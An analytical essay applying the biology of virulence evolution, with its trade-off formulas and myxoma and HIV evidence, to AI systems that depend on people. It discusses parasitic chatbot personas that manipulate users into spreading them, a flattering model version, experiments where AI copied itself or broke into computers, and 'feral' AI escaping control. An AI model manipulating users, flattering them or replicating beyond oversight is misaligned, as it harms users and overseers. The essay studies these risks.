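# Virulence evolution as a model for AI systems that depend on people

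## The question and the biology behind it

Biologists who study the evolution of virulence try to explain why some organisms that live on another make it ill or kill it, while others do it no harm or keep it healthy. AI systems depend on people for nearly everything that keeps them running. Since 2025, several writers on artificial intelligence have used ideas from virulence research to ask whether a system that can persist or spread only through people will be good for them because of that dependence.

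Two invented cases suggest opposite answers, although the AI system in each depends entirely on its users. In the first, a bookkeeper pays every month for an AI assistant. Her business does well with its help, so she renews, buys a second licence when she hires a clerk, and the company that sells the assistant builds its next version along the same lines. The assistant spreads because she prospers. In the second, a man talks every night to a chatbot character that tells him he has awakened a conscious being. At its urging, he posts its messages on forums, along with a text that other people can paste into their own chatbots to bring up the same character. The character can spread this way even if he is doing badly, and it may spread faster if he neglects his job to post more.

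### Hosts, parasites and partners

A symbiont, in the broad sense, is an organism that lives on or in another organism, its host, as bacteria live in the human gut. A parasite is a symbiont that lowers its host's fitness, which is the host's success in surviving and reproducing. A tapeworm, for example, takes food from its host's intestine. A mutualist raises its host's fitness. The bacterium *Buchnera* is a mutualist that lives inside the cells of aphids and makes amino acids that they need but that are scarce in the plant sap they eat. Parasites and mutualists are the two ends of a continuum, and many organisms fall in between.

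Virulence is the amount of harm a symbiont does to its host. Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, define it as a loss of host fitness, mostly through death and partly through lower fertility. Most mathematical models include only the extra deaths. Virulence depends on the pairing of symbiont and host more than on the symbiont alone. The myxoma virus, for example, causes a mild disease in the Brazilian cottontail, its original host, and a mostly fatal one in the European rabbit. For AI, virulence must also include lost money, lost time, broken friendships and false beliefs, which are harder to count than deaths.

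Symbionts reach their next host by two main routes. In vertical transmission, they pass from a host to its offspring. The bacterium *Buchnera*, for example, passes from a mother aphid to her young, so it spreads only when aphids reproduce. In horizontal transmission, symbionts pass between unrelated hosts, as cold viruses do. Some symbionts use both routes.

Dependence on a host does not determine whether an organism harms or helps it. Neither an adult tapeworm nor *Buchnera* can live without a host, but the tapeworm harms its host while *Buchnera* helps. The difference must come from how each came to be the way it is, which for living things means natural selection.

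### What selection needs

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differential reproduction. Suppose a rabbit virus has several strains, some of which kill in ten days and others in thirty (variation), and slow strains have slow descendants (inheritance). Suppose also that rabbits with a slow strain live longer and so infect more rabbits than those with a fast one (differential reproduction). Slow strains will then become more common with each round of infection. If all the strains were alike, if slow viruses had offspring of random speed, or if speed made no difference to spread, nothing would change except by chance.

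The viruses in this example have no goals. The outcome also depends on the last assumption, which could easily have been different. If the fast strains had infected more rabbits in their ten days than the slow ones did in thirty, the same process would have made the disease deadlier.

### How biologists changed their minds

For much of the twentieth century, biologists mostly believed that every parasite becomes harmless given enough time, a supposed law now known as the avirulence hypothesis. It grew out of the work of Theobald Smith, an American pathologist, who reasoned that a strain which kills its host cuts short its own spread, so the deadliest strains should lose out. Alizon and Méthot (2018) note in *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases* that Smith's own theory was more complex than the usual account of it. They also recall that Louis Pasteur had already seen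 virulence increase when he passed a microbe through a series of new hosts. The microbe could become more dangerous to them and less dangerous to its old host.

Biologists trusted the law enough to use it to judge how old an association between parasite and host was. "If you found a virulent association, you assumed it was recent," the evolutionary biologist Bruce Levin told Science (2003). The myxoma virus seemed to confirm the law. In the 1950s scientists used it against the European rabbits that had overrun Australia. At first it killed almost every rabbit it infected, but it soon became much milder.

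Then the decline stopped, while the virus was still killing many of its hosts. Kun and colleagues add that very virulent strains still circulate, and that as the rabbits evolved resistance, newer variants of the virus became better at suppressing the rabbits' immune systems. Smallpox, by contrast, grew deadlier over the centuries. Researchers had expected HIV to weaken as it adapted to people. It did so in Uganda, but its virulence did not change in Switzerland and increased in Italy, the United States and the Netherlands.

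The reasoning was also flawed. A parasite that destroys its hosts may be doomed in the long run, but selection acts on differences between strains competing now. A strain that spreads faster this year displaces its milder rivals even if the whole parasite population suffers for it later. Ebert and Bull (2008) open their chapter on virulence with a similar point from the biologist George C. Williams, who wrote in 1966 that selection is "not a mechanism that can anticipate possible extinction".

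Critics had raised important objections since the 1940s to the old view that successful parasites become harmless, according to *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses*, but that view gave way only in the early 1980s. In *Coevolution of hosts and parasites*, Anderson and May (1982) complained that most medical and ecological texts made "unsupported statements" to this effect. They agreed that a parasite loses out when its host dies. But a strain that multiplies quickly inside its host may also infect more new hosts each day, or hold out longer against the immune system, and if that gain outweighs the loss, selection favors the harmful strain. Around the same time, Paul Ewald linked harm to how a parasite spreads. A mosquito-borne parasite loses little when its host is too ill to get up, whereas a cold virus does better if its host is out among other people.

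Neither line of argument implies that parasites must become more harmful. Selection favours whichever strain spreads best, which may be mild, deadly or, quite often, something in between, depending on the conditions in which it spreads. In *Death is overrated*, Kennedy (2023) lists the possible reasons why a disease continues to harm its hosts: no milder variants arise, selection against the harm is too weak, or the harm benefits the pathogen. Most biologists now accept the last explanation for most pathogens, although Kennedy concedes that direct experimental support for the trade-off between spreading and keeping a host alive comes from rather few host-pathogen systems.

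The hope that AI will be good for people because it needs them is close to the avirulence hypothesis. Both rest on the assumption that a symbiont will not harm its host because doing so would eventually be bad for the symbiont.

### What AI systems need people for

An AI model is a very large file of numbers that does nothing until somebody runs it. Hosting it takes chips, electricity and space, which a company or a private owner has to supply. The money for this comes from subscribers, firms that pay by use, and investors. An AI agent, which carries out tasks with software as well as answering questions, also needs accounts with email providers, cloud services and shops, which mostly expect their customers to be people or companies. A model has no legal identity, so it cannot own a bank balance or sign a lease in its own name and has to work through a human who can.

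People supply attention as well. A chatbot character appears only while somebody is talking to it, and returns only if that person reopens the conversation or brings the character's description into a new one. Approval matters earlier, during training. Developers adjust chat models partly according to how people rate their answers, so whatever the raters like becomes more common in the next version.

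None of these is the same as the person's welfare. People pay for things that do them no good, and they give attention to things that make them miserable. Approval probably differs most from welfare, because flattery earns it so easily. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written with AI help, reports that OpenAI tested an excessively flattering version of its model GPT-4o in April 2025 and that the users who tried it came back more often. The post is weak evidence on its own, but if it is right, the version did better by the company's measure of success without necessarily helping its users.

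At present, most of these needs belong to the company that sells the system, and the system benefits only indirectly. An agent that had to pay its own running costs would have such needs itself. One commenter on *Persona Parasitology*, a forum post from early 2026, expects that if large numbers of such agents ever run on their own, selection will favour those that make money, obtain computing power, copy themselves and gain influence over people, possibly by parasitic means.

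### From parasites to personas

The biological language entered the AI discussion in earnest on 11 September 2025, when Adele Lopez posted *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Lopez (2025) described "spiral personas", characters that chatbots had adopted with many different users. These personas talked mystically about spirals and awakening, and their users helped them spread. Lopez called a persona parasitic only if it fed its user's delusions and those delusions in turn helped such personas multiply.

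Some earlier versions of the idea came up in the comments. Vanessa Kosoy recalled an argument made ten years earlier that an AI optimised for human approval might produce a "hyper-efficient memetic virus", a pattern of ideas that spreads unusually well between people. John David Pressman had suggested in November 2022 that when people choose which AI text to post online, they could be selecting for characters that try to copy themselves.

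The word was also disputed by a commenter called nostalgebraist, who pointed out that people who post on behalf of a sentient being they believe is in trouble are acting out of altruism, however misguided, while hosts in nature do not usually volunteer. This may well be right about the people, and it matters for anyone who wants to help them, but the biological definition depends on whether the host is worse off, whatever the host's reasons. *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI*, a reply from later that autumn, proposed widening the term to cover any system that uses people as mere vehicles for its goals. That is too broad, because by the same standard a flower would be a parasite of the bees that carry its pollen, even though it feeds them.

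*Persona Parasitology* then examined what the comparison predicts. The post argues that parasitism has evolved dozens of times and tends to appear wherever there are resources, a way to capture them, and a way to reproduce and reach new hosts. Human attention, time and behaviour are resources, and persuasive text can capture them. Three parasitologists read the post and found its parasitology broadly sensible.

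Whether the theory applies to AI depends on the three conditions for selection, and one commenter raises a serious objection. Living things vary because copying DNA introduces errors, but a computer copies a model's weights exactly, and the differences between one model and the next come from training, which engineers direct. On this view, AI systems are designed rather than descended from one another, so Darwin's theory explains little about them. Another commenter replied that models which work well and prove popular bring their makers money, which the makers use to train successors by similar methods on similar data. This process is real, but a new model resembles its predecessor much less reliably than a young virus resembles its parent. Text that users paste from one chatbot into another is a better candidate, because it is passed on nearly word for word, with small changes as people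 edit it. How far the theory applies therefore depends on what is being copied.

Where the model applies, an AI system that spreads only when its present users do well should come to benefit them over many rounds of copying. If a system spreads by reaching new people, it should come to exploit its present users to the extent that doing so brings in more. *Persona Parasitology* gives a testable version: personas that get their users to post a great deal online should be more harmful than personas that keep up a long private relationship with one user.

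A long private relationship between a user and an AI persona resembles vertical transmission only if the system gains when the user's life goes well, and the user's continued return is not evidence that it does. The same post warns of personas that might draw as much devotion as possible from a user while stopping just short of leaving him unable to function. Such a persona could keep its host for years without making him any better off.

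## What is copied, and who the host is

We can't use the theory of virulence to predict anything about an AI system until we identify the replicator, the thing that leaves varying copies of itself for selection to act on. For a virus, the replicator is the genome and the host is whoever falls ill. With AI, at least four things leave copies. A person who pastes a text into a new chatbot copies a few hundred words. A company that starts its chatbot on more servers copies the model's weights, the file of numbers that the chatbot runs on. Each kind of copy spreads at its own speed and harms different people.

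### Four candidates

The smallest candidate for what is copied is a passage of text that brings up a particular persona when somebody pastes it into a chatbot. Users make small changes to the wording, chatbots rewrite it, and anyone can combine two such texts. *Persona Parasitology* concedes that this mixing makes the text's lines of descent less stable than those of most parasites. It also supposes that a generation might last days or weeks. Text that reaches a new model only through its training data has to wait for the next training run. The host is the person who talks to the persona, and virulence is whatever that person loses as a result, such as sleep, savings, friends or a grip on what is real. The text also needs a model to run it, so the model is in a sense a second host, but nobody can yet say what it would mean for a model to be worse off.

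Many agents run on the same model and differ only in their configuration, which consists of their instructions, their memory of earlier work and the software tools they can use. Anyone with access to a configuration can copy it in seconds. It changes when a user edits the instructions or the agent adds to its memory, and a copy starts with everything the original has learned. Biologists call such inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and genetic inheritance mostly does not work this way. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, 2026) lists it among the reasons AI could evolve faster than living things.

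The philosopher Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experiment in which a program takes an agent from an archive, has a language model write a changed version of it, and tests that version on programming problems. Whether the new agent has offspring depends largely on the results. A generation in the experiment lasts as long as the writing and testing take, while outside the laboratory it lasts until somebody next copies the agent's configuration, which could be an hour or a year. The host is the person or firm that lends the agent accounts, money and computers. Virulence includes unpaid bills, leaked data and blame for what the agent did in the host's name.

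A model's weights are a stranger case because they are copied exactly. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich point out that selection needs copying that is accurate but imperfect. They class most computer viruses as a marginal kind of Darwinian evolution because these viruses copy themselves without variation. By the same measure, the running copies of a single model are marginal too.

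Variation enters when a company trains a successor. The financial economists Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, therefore take the whole lineage of models as their unit. They say a lineage reproduces through deployment and through distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another, and varies through training. The blogger bturtel, in *Darwin's LLMs*, proposes a smaller replicator: the traits and patterns of weights that make a model more likely to leave copies. Traits such as politeness recur from model to model, but two models trained separately can share a trait without sharing any sequence of weights, so developers recreate the trait more than they copy it. A generation lasts some months, until the company replaces the model. The company that pays for the chips is the direct host, and its users are indirect hosts. The two can fare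 quite differently, as they may have with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

A commercial product line can outlast every model it uses, because the company replaces the weights but keeps the name, design, prices and measures of success. Boudry and Friederich grant that markets meet the minimal conditions for selection: products vary, most descend from earlier products, and buyers decide which lines continue. Yet companies also borrow from competitors, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers can redesign a product all at once. The host is the customer, who may not be the user. When the bookkeeper buys a licence for her clerk, the product's future depends on her satisfaction, and it could serve her well while making the clerk's work worse.

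The generation lengths in this table are rough estimates.

| Candidate | What leaves copies | Source of variation | One generation | Host | Virulence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text pattern behind a persona | The wording of a prompt or post | Edits by users, rewriting by chatbots, splicing | Days to weeks; longer through training data | The person who talks to the persona | Delusion, lost sleep, money and friends |
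| Agent configuration | Instructions, memory and tools | Edits by users, new memories, self-modification | Minutes to months | The person or firm that lends accounts and money | Debts, leaked data, legal blame |
| Model weights and successors | Exact files; methods, data and outputs for successors | Training | Months | The company that runs the model, then its users | Losses to the company, harm to users |
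| Product line | Design, brand, prices and measures of success | Engineering, imitation of competitors | One release to the next | The paying customer, and the user if different | Wasted money and time, harmful habits |

### When the host is everyone

Models of virulence usually describe what a symbiont does to the individual that carries it. In Lo and Zhao's model, the host is the whole human population, and this undermines the idea that AI systems will treat people well because they depend on them. An AI system in the model can devote part of its resources to serving people or use everything for its own replication. Suppose one lineage serves people well, and they grow richer and run more AI of every kind. That lineage has given up resources it could have used to replicate, while its selfish rivals gain the same growth without giving up any. Selection therefore favours the lineages that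 do nothing for people, even though every lineage needs them.

In this model, helping people benefits a lineage only if people direct their support to the systems that helped. Lo and Zhao use the example of a failure that hits every copy of a model at once because the copies share weights and infrastructure. If people restore helpful systems first, a lineage that gave up something to help them is in effect insured against such a failure. It loses this benefit if people are too bad at telling helpful systems from selfish ones, or if AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves.

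In the model, AI that cannot restore itself never drives people to extinction, even where selection favours AI that gives them no help at all. If the human population shrinks, AI loses the help it needs to recover from failures, becomes scarcer, and so does less damage. Avoiding extinction is a very low standard of safety, and the result follows from assumed growth rates that nobody has checked against data.

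### The persona as a symptom

*Persona Parasitology* identifies the parasite as a pattern of information that can exist in models and in people. A spiral persona, the character with a name and a manner that users meet, is a symptom of that pattern, roughly as a cough is a symptom of a cold virus. The persona is not itself the parasite, even though it reappears in each new conversation. The post also treats the model that plays the persona, like the user who falls under its influence, as only the material through which the parasite spreads.

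If so, a persona's intentions reveal little about the pattern behind it. A persona might sincerely want friendship between people and machines, and ask its user to share its story so that others may find the same comfort. Because it is sincere, users trust it and pass on the text, which then outlasts texts that produce colder or more obviously scheming characters. Meanwhile, its user may be losing his friends. Developers who screened for deception would find nothing wrong, because the persona deceives nobody. The post adds that selection might favour personas that appear to suffer, or even ones that do.

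The logic is sound. People with good intentions can also do harm, as when a sincere believer recruits friends into a ruinous sect. But "symptom" understates the persona's role, because some symptoms don't affect a parasite's spread, while the persona's conduct is how the text gets users to copy it. Biologists would call that conduct part of the phenotype, the observable traits through which genes affect their own success. A persona that was both kind and perceptive would notice its user's decline and tell him to stop posting, and its text would then spread less. Kind acts would often hinder a harmful pattern in this way, even though a kind manner can help it spread. An observer can therefore still learn a good deal from a persona by watching what it gets its user to do.

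It is harder to show that the patterns descend from one another at all. A model trained on a great deal of mystical writing might produce the same persona for thousands of users who have never seen each other's texts. The likeness would then come from the model's training, not from selection among texts. *Persona Parasitology* allows for this in a footnote comparing the patterns to prions, misfolded proteins that can arise on their own and then cause neighbouring proteins to misfold. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by changing an arbitrary detail in a widely shared text and checking whether the change appears in later personas. Lopez's reports of personas moving between users and models suggest that some copying happens, but they don't show how much of the likeness it accounts for.

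### Design, tactics and selection

A chatbot's behaviour depends above all on its weights, which engineers set by gradient descent. A program measures how far the model's output falls short of a target, such as the next word of a real text or a high score from a rater. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the shortfall, and repeats this an enormous number of times. No models compete or have offspring in this process. The commenter on *Persona Parasitology* who regards AI systems as designed rather than descended from one another adds that a capable one would become a parasite by choosing to, which the commenter calls "economic" rather than "evolutionary" parasitism. A general reasoner with a goal could trade with one person, exploit another and leave a third alone, depending on what served the goal.

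If exploitation is a tactic, an AI's professed values matter a great deal, because an agent that cared about people could decline to use it, but if exploitation evolves, all that matters is which variants leave more copies. The two accounts also differ over foresight. Selection cannot anticipate a parasite's extinction, as Williams observed, but a planner can anticipate the loss of its host. A planning AI that needed its users might therefore spare them for its own sake, which makes dependence a better reason for hope than it ever was in biology. This restraint would last only while the planner expected to keep needing those particular users and could not easily replace them.

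Another commenter objected that an AI can improve a message directly by modelling its audience, without waiting for lucky mutations. The post's author replied that selection and design mix, as they do in human culture. People kept ways of preparing food because they worked, without knowing why. Religions have had deliberate missionaries, but much of their spread happened because whatever appealed to people survived. The author expects any one AI's reasoning to cover a small part of what might spread well, and a mass of half-random variation to cover far more, but is very unsure. The author added that if developers learn to catch malicious intentions, selection will still favour benign intentions that happen to spread well.

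The objection from gradient descent is largely right about weights, but it does not rule out selection among text patterns. A model can stay the same for months while thousands of texts compete for a place in its conversations. Chain letters competed for people's attention in the same way, and explaining this does not require assuming that the readers' brains were evolving at the same time. Whether the reader evolved or was engineered does not determine what happens to the texts.

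Deliberate improvement is probably much faster than selection, and it can go wrong in its own way. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study both points in a simple population whose members choose between two actions, A and B. In each generation only one action lets them reproduce, and it is the same one for everybody. If A succeeds with probability *p* and a share *f* of a lineage chooses A, the lineage falls short of its best possible growth in each generation by

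*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

The loss is zero when *f* equals *p*. If A succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the members split evenly between the actions, the formula gives about 0.19, so the lineage typically multiplies by a factor about 17.5 per cent smaller than it could have.

If the environment changes so that the old split no longer suits it, selection alone removes the loss by multiplying the members that already behave correctly. This can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. When learning is effective enough, members that learn and pass on what they have learned adapt sooner, and members that also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best adapt soonest.

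Lo and Zhao then give the self-improving agents a mistaken target. With more search, the agents reach the wrong behaviour faster, even as their measured performance rises. A company that trains a model on user approval has the same problem to the extent that approval differs from users' welfare. An AI could therefore come to exploit people without a long history of selection, and without anyone, including the AI, deciding that it should.

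### Domesticated and feral AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a much bolder claim for selection in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. As Boudry and Friederich summarise it, he argues that AI systems in a competitive economy will meet the three conditions for selection, because there are many systems, they differ in fitness, and developers keep and copy some of their features. Selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when it benefits relatives or others return the favour, and Hendrycks doubts that these would hold for AI far more capable than people. He therefore expects the most selfish and domineering systems to prevail.

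Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet the three conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, but dogs meet them too. Breeders kill aggressive puppies or keep them from mating, which has made many breeds meek and obedient. The conditions can be met no matter who or what does the selecting. They argue that Hendrycks starts from this broad definition and then draws a conclusion that only blind, unguided selection would support.

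Boudry and Friederich base their own distinction, between domesticated and feral, on who controls reproduction. A species is domesticated when people decide which individuals breed, and feral when it escapes and breeds as it likes. House cats fall in between, since most choose their own mates. AI is domesticated by this test because developers decide which systems to build, release and retire. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by outbreeding its rivals. Feral AI would copy itself without supervision and compete for computing power and money. They agree with Hendrycks that this would be gravely dangerous.

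*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) makes a very similar distinction. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment. The paper cites Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites appeared there without anyone designing them, and parasites of those parasites appeared later.

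Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how near AI has come to such conditions. They see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step in that direction. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests that determine which of its agents reproduce, so this is still selective breeding. Müller and colleagues also think the comparison with dogs and cattle is misleading. Farmers bred for milk or fur, which didn't affect their control over the animals, but developers breed AI for intelligence, which could help it escape their control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. That is a fair reply to the idea that intelligence brings ambition, but it is less convincing for agents that work with email, money and software, because a chess program can only play chess.

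Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour in tests, which may never reveal a rare but catastrophic fault. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They concede that this ability did not evolve, but it removes one of the obstacles to uncontrolled evolution. If AI did get loose, any imperfect attempt to stamp it out would favour the variants best at evading it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. A reader of his essay added in his support that feral dogs keep many of the traits that breeders gave their ancestors, so feral AI might also stay fairly docile, at least at first.

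The most useful exchange on whether AI will benefit the people it depends on is about who the breeders are. Müller and colleagues note that even if developers select for docility, the platforms that use their models may select for engagement or virality. Boudry replies that such selection is still human breeding. He compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible, where the harm comes from people seeking profit, not from blind evolution. Boudry and Friederich also insist that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have bred dogs to fight.

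This is a good answer to Hendrycks's claim about selfish AI, but it is much less reassuring for the user, who is the host but seldom the breeder. A cigarette does the same harm to a smoker's lungs whether it evolved or a company designed it. Boudry describes current AI as helpful and obedient to the point of sycophancy, as one would expect if companies bred it to please. Domestication makes an AI suit whoever controls its reproduction, and the user benefits only as far as that party's interests match the user's own.

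### How strongly each candidate evolves today

Product lines already undergo real selection, since customers' spending decides which ones continue, but most of their variation comes from people trying to predict what will sell. Biology can help us ask whether a product earns more when its users do well or merely when they keep paying, but it can't give us a rate of evolution or a reliable forecast. The same is true of model weights, where the comparison is even weaker because what looks like evolution from one model to the next is mostly engineering under commercial pressure.

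Text patterns come closest to a wild parasite. People pass them on with small changes, some spread further than others, and no breeder controls the process. Boudry and Friederich argue that the idea of selfish replicators explains most when nobody is consciously selecting, and they give superstitions and addictions as examples of ideas that spread against people's interests. A user may deliberately post a persona's text to help a being he believes in, but he is hardly choosing how harmful the next version will be. But selection on these texts is probably weak at present, because they have few hosts, they have had little time for many generations, and a company can wipe out their habitat by replacing a model.

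Agent configurations could change most. They already vary and pass on what they have learned, but people still do nearly all the copying and choosing. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for regulators to measure when a deployment has become able to evolve, and to examine the system around a model as well as the model. For agents, a reasonable measure would be the share of copies that no person approved. If that share grew large, the person named on an agent's account would be its host without having bred it.

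## How much harm pays: the trade-off between spreading and keeping a host

A symbiont that needs a living host can still benefit from harming it, if doing so helps the symbiont gain new hosts faster than it uses up old ones. In 1982 Anderson and May put this argument into a formula that most work on virulence still uses. It measures a parasite's success by R0, the number of new infections that one infected host causes in a population where everyone else can still catch the disease.

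### The formula

Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, write it as

R0 = β*S* / (μ + ν + γ).

The top line is the rate at which an infected host infects others. *S* is the density of susceptible hosts, meaning those that can still catch the parasite. β (beta), the transmission rate, is how often an infected host meets any one of them, multiplied by the chance that a meeting passes the parasite on. The bottom line is the total rate at which infections end. It adds μ (mu), the rate at which hosts die of other causes, ν (nu), the extra death rate that the parasite causes, and γ (gamma), the rate at which hosts recover. Virulence in this model is only ν. The average duration of an infection is one divided by the total rate, so infections that end at a rate of 0.1 a week last ten weeks on average. R0 is therefore the number of new infections a host causes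 each week multiplied by the average number of weeks its infection lasts.

According to the trade-off hypothesis, a parasite cannot spread faster from a host without shortening its time in that host, because the multiplication that lets it infect others also damages the host, so β and ν rise together. If ν could fall while everything else stayed the same, a milder strain would always have the higher R0, and the avirulence hypothesis would be correct.

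### A worked example

Suppose that transmission rises with virulence according to

β = *b*ν / (*h* + ν).

Here *b* is the ceiling on the transmission rate, and *h* is the virulence at which a strain reaches half of that ceiling. A strain that did no harm would not spread at all, and each further bit of harm buys less spread than the one before. A small increase in ν raises transmission by the proportion 1/ν − 1/(*h* + ν) for each unit of added virulence, and shortens the infection by the proportion 1/(μ + ν + γ). R0 peaks where the gain equals the loss. Multiplying out gives ν² = *h*(μ + γ), so the best virulence for the parasite is

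ν* = √(*h*(μ + γ)).

With *h* = 0.4 and μ + γ = 0.1 a week, ν* is 0.2. In the table, *bS*, the highest possible number of new infections per host, is 3 a week.

| Virulence ν | New infections a week | Weeks an infection lasts | R0 | R0 if μ + γ rises to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

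The mildest strain keeps its hosts six times as long as the deadliest but spreads a sixth as fast, so the two have the same R0. The strain with a virulence of 0.2 outcompetes both.

In the last column, hosts disappear four times as fast for reasons unconnected with the harm, and the optimum doubles to 0.4 because a parasite gains less by sparing a host that will soon be gone anyway. Cressler and colleagues call this one of the theory's most widely accepted predictions. Virulence did increase when researchers passed parasites through hosts with artificially short lives. In another experiment, however, replacing 80 per cent of the hosts made the parasite milder, which theorists later attributed to weaker competition among strains sharing a host. If the prediction carries over to AI, a product whose customers come and go quickly will do best by taking more from each of them while they stay.

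The formula for ν* does not include *S*, the number of susceptible hosts. Halving *S* halves every strain's R0, so their ranking stays the same. Ebert and Bull, in *Challenging the trade-off model for the evolution of virulence*, therefore reject the popular idea that a parasite with fewer chances to spread must become milder to keep its hosts alive. By the same reasoning, a rule that made it harder for an AI product to find new users would not, in a settled market, make the product better for its existing users.

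### When more harm is always better

The optimum exists only because the returns to harm diminish. Suppose instead that β = *k*ν, so that twice the harm always brings twice the spread. R0 is then *kS*ν/(μ + ν + γ), which keeps rising with ν towards a limit of *kS*. If *kS* is 5 and μ + γ is still 0.1, R0 is 3.3 at a virulence of 0.2, 4.4 at 0.8 and 4.9 at 8. Once the parasite causes most of the deaths, doubling its virulence doubles the rate of spread but doesn't quite halve the length of an infection, so R0 still rises slightly. Visher, Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, therefore expect a linear trade-off to produce maximum virulence. There is also no intermediate optimum if each increase in harm adds more spread than the last.

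The result changes if a harmless strain can already spread. Let β = *a* + *k*ν, where *a* is the transmission rate without any harm. R0 now rises with ν only if *k*(μ + γ) is greater than *a*. If it is smaller, the harmless strain does best. This model may fit AI better than it fits most diseases, because people recommend a useful product even if it harms no one. Harm then raises R0 only if it adds enough spread to what usefulness already brings, and less added spread is needed where users would soon have left anyway.

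The outcome therefore depends on the shape of the curve in each case. Ebert and Bull complained in 2003 that biologists had rarely mentioned this condition, let alone supported it with data.

### Rabbits and HIV

The myxoma virus provided the first good evidence. The course notes *evolution of virulence* summarise measurements of strains sorted into grades by virulence. The deadliest grade killed more than 99 per cent of rabbits, which survived for less than 13 days. The mildest killed fewer than half, and survival times exceeded 50 days. The deadlier strains also reached higher concentrations in the skin, where mosquitoes pick up the virus, and a mosquito's chance of infection rose in proportion to that concentration. A milder strain therefore had longer to spread but was less likely to infect each mosquito that bit the rabbit. Anderson and May's analysis relied on a different advantage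 of virulence, that rabbits cleared the more virulent strains more slowly. They too found that strains of intermediate virulence were the most successful.

Ebert and Bull doubt that the rabbits are a fair test, because the scientists chose an extremely lethal strain and released it into an unfamiliar host. Selection made that strain less lethal, but this does not show that selection can finely adjust virulence within the normal range. The decline fits the theory, but it would also fit many other trade-off curves in which a virus does worse if it kills nearly every host within a fortnight.

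HIV offers a test of this trade-off without anyone deliberately releasing a virus. After the early weeks of an untreated infection, the amount of virus in the blood settles at a fairly steady level called the set-point viral load, which varies greatly between people. A high set-point makes a person more infectious but brings on AIDS sooner. In *Variation in HIV-1 set-point viral load*, Fraser, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2007) asked which level would lead to the most new infections over the whole symptom-free period. According to HealthDay's *HIV Transmission Highest for Intermediate Viral Loads*, they took the length of that period from 123 homosexual men in the Netherlands and the effect on infectiousness from earlier studies of heterosexuals in Zambia and Uganda. Infectiousness multiplied by duration was highest at intermediate loads. aidsmap's *Paradox* gives the average set-points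 as 22,908 copies of the virus per millilitre of blood in the Dutch group and 54,954 in the Zambian one, both very close to the level calculated to cause the most infections.

Selection on the virus can explain this match only if the virus partly determines the set-point and passes that influence on. *HIV-1 Transmitting Couples Have Similar Viral Load Set-Points in Rakai, Uganda* compared 97 couples in which one partner had probably infected the other. Belonging to the same couple accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in set-points, and for 27 per cent among 29 couples where genetic evidence strongly supported the link. The virus therefore seems to carry part of the trait from one host to the next, but far from all of it. Set-points can also change within a few years. In *Viral Load Levels Measured at Set-Point Have Risen Over the Last Decade*, Gras, Jurriaans and colleagues (2009) examined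 906 untreated patients in the Netherlands and found an increase.

A few years before, Ebert and Bull had noted that much HIV transmission appears to happen within months of infection, while deaths peak about ten years after it. A virus that has already spread loses little when its host dies. Fraser and colleagues' calculation concerns the long symptom-free stage, so it does not remove this objection. As they pointed out, it also implies that a treatment that lowered the viral load only from high to intermediate could help the patient and still lead to more infections.

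### What the wider evidence supports

In *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission* (2019), Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues looked for the same pattern across animal diseases, including human ones. They went through 6,122 studies and found 29 with usable data on at least one link in the theory. They put the measurements on a common scale, then fitted the same type of curve to each data set.

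Acevedo and colleagues found that parasites that multiplied faster inside their hosts did more harm. Across 14 studies, an increase of one standard deviation in multiplication went with an increase of about 0.64 in virulence (standard error 0.17). Faster-multiplying parasites also spread more, with a slope of 0.94 across ten studies, or 0.77 without one especially influential study. But when they compared virulence with transmission directly, across nine studies, they found no detectable link (slope −0.02, standard error 0.29). They also could not establish that any of the curves flattened out, as an optimum requires. Only Anderson and May's study had suitable data on virulence and recovery.

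These results support the mechanism behind the trade-off better than the trade-off itself. The lack of a clear link between virulence and transmission may reflect poor data, since the margin of error is wide enough to include a fairly strong relationship in either direction. More than half of those nine studies were also of parasites carried by insects or other intermediaries, which the simplest version of the theory does not cover.

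A comparison between species seems to fit the theory less well. In *Growth rate, transmission mode and virulence in human pathogens*, Leggett, Cornwallis and colleagues (2017) compared 61 human pathogens and found that slower-growing ones were more virulent, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. But different species can have quite different trade-off curves, and Cressler and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is between populations of the same parasite or of close relatives. The finding is a better argument against predicting an unfamiliar symbiont's harm from its growth rate alone than against the trade-off theory.

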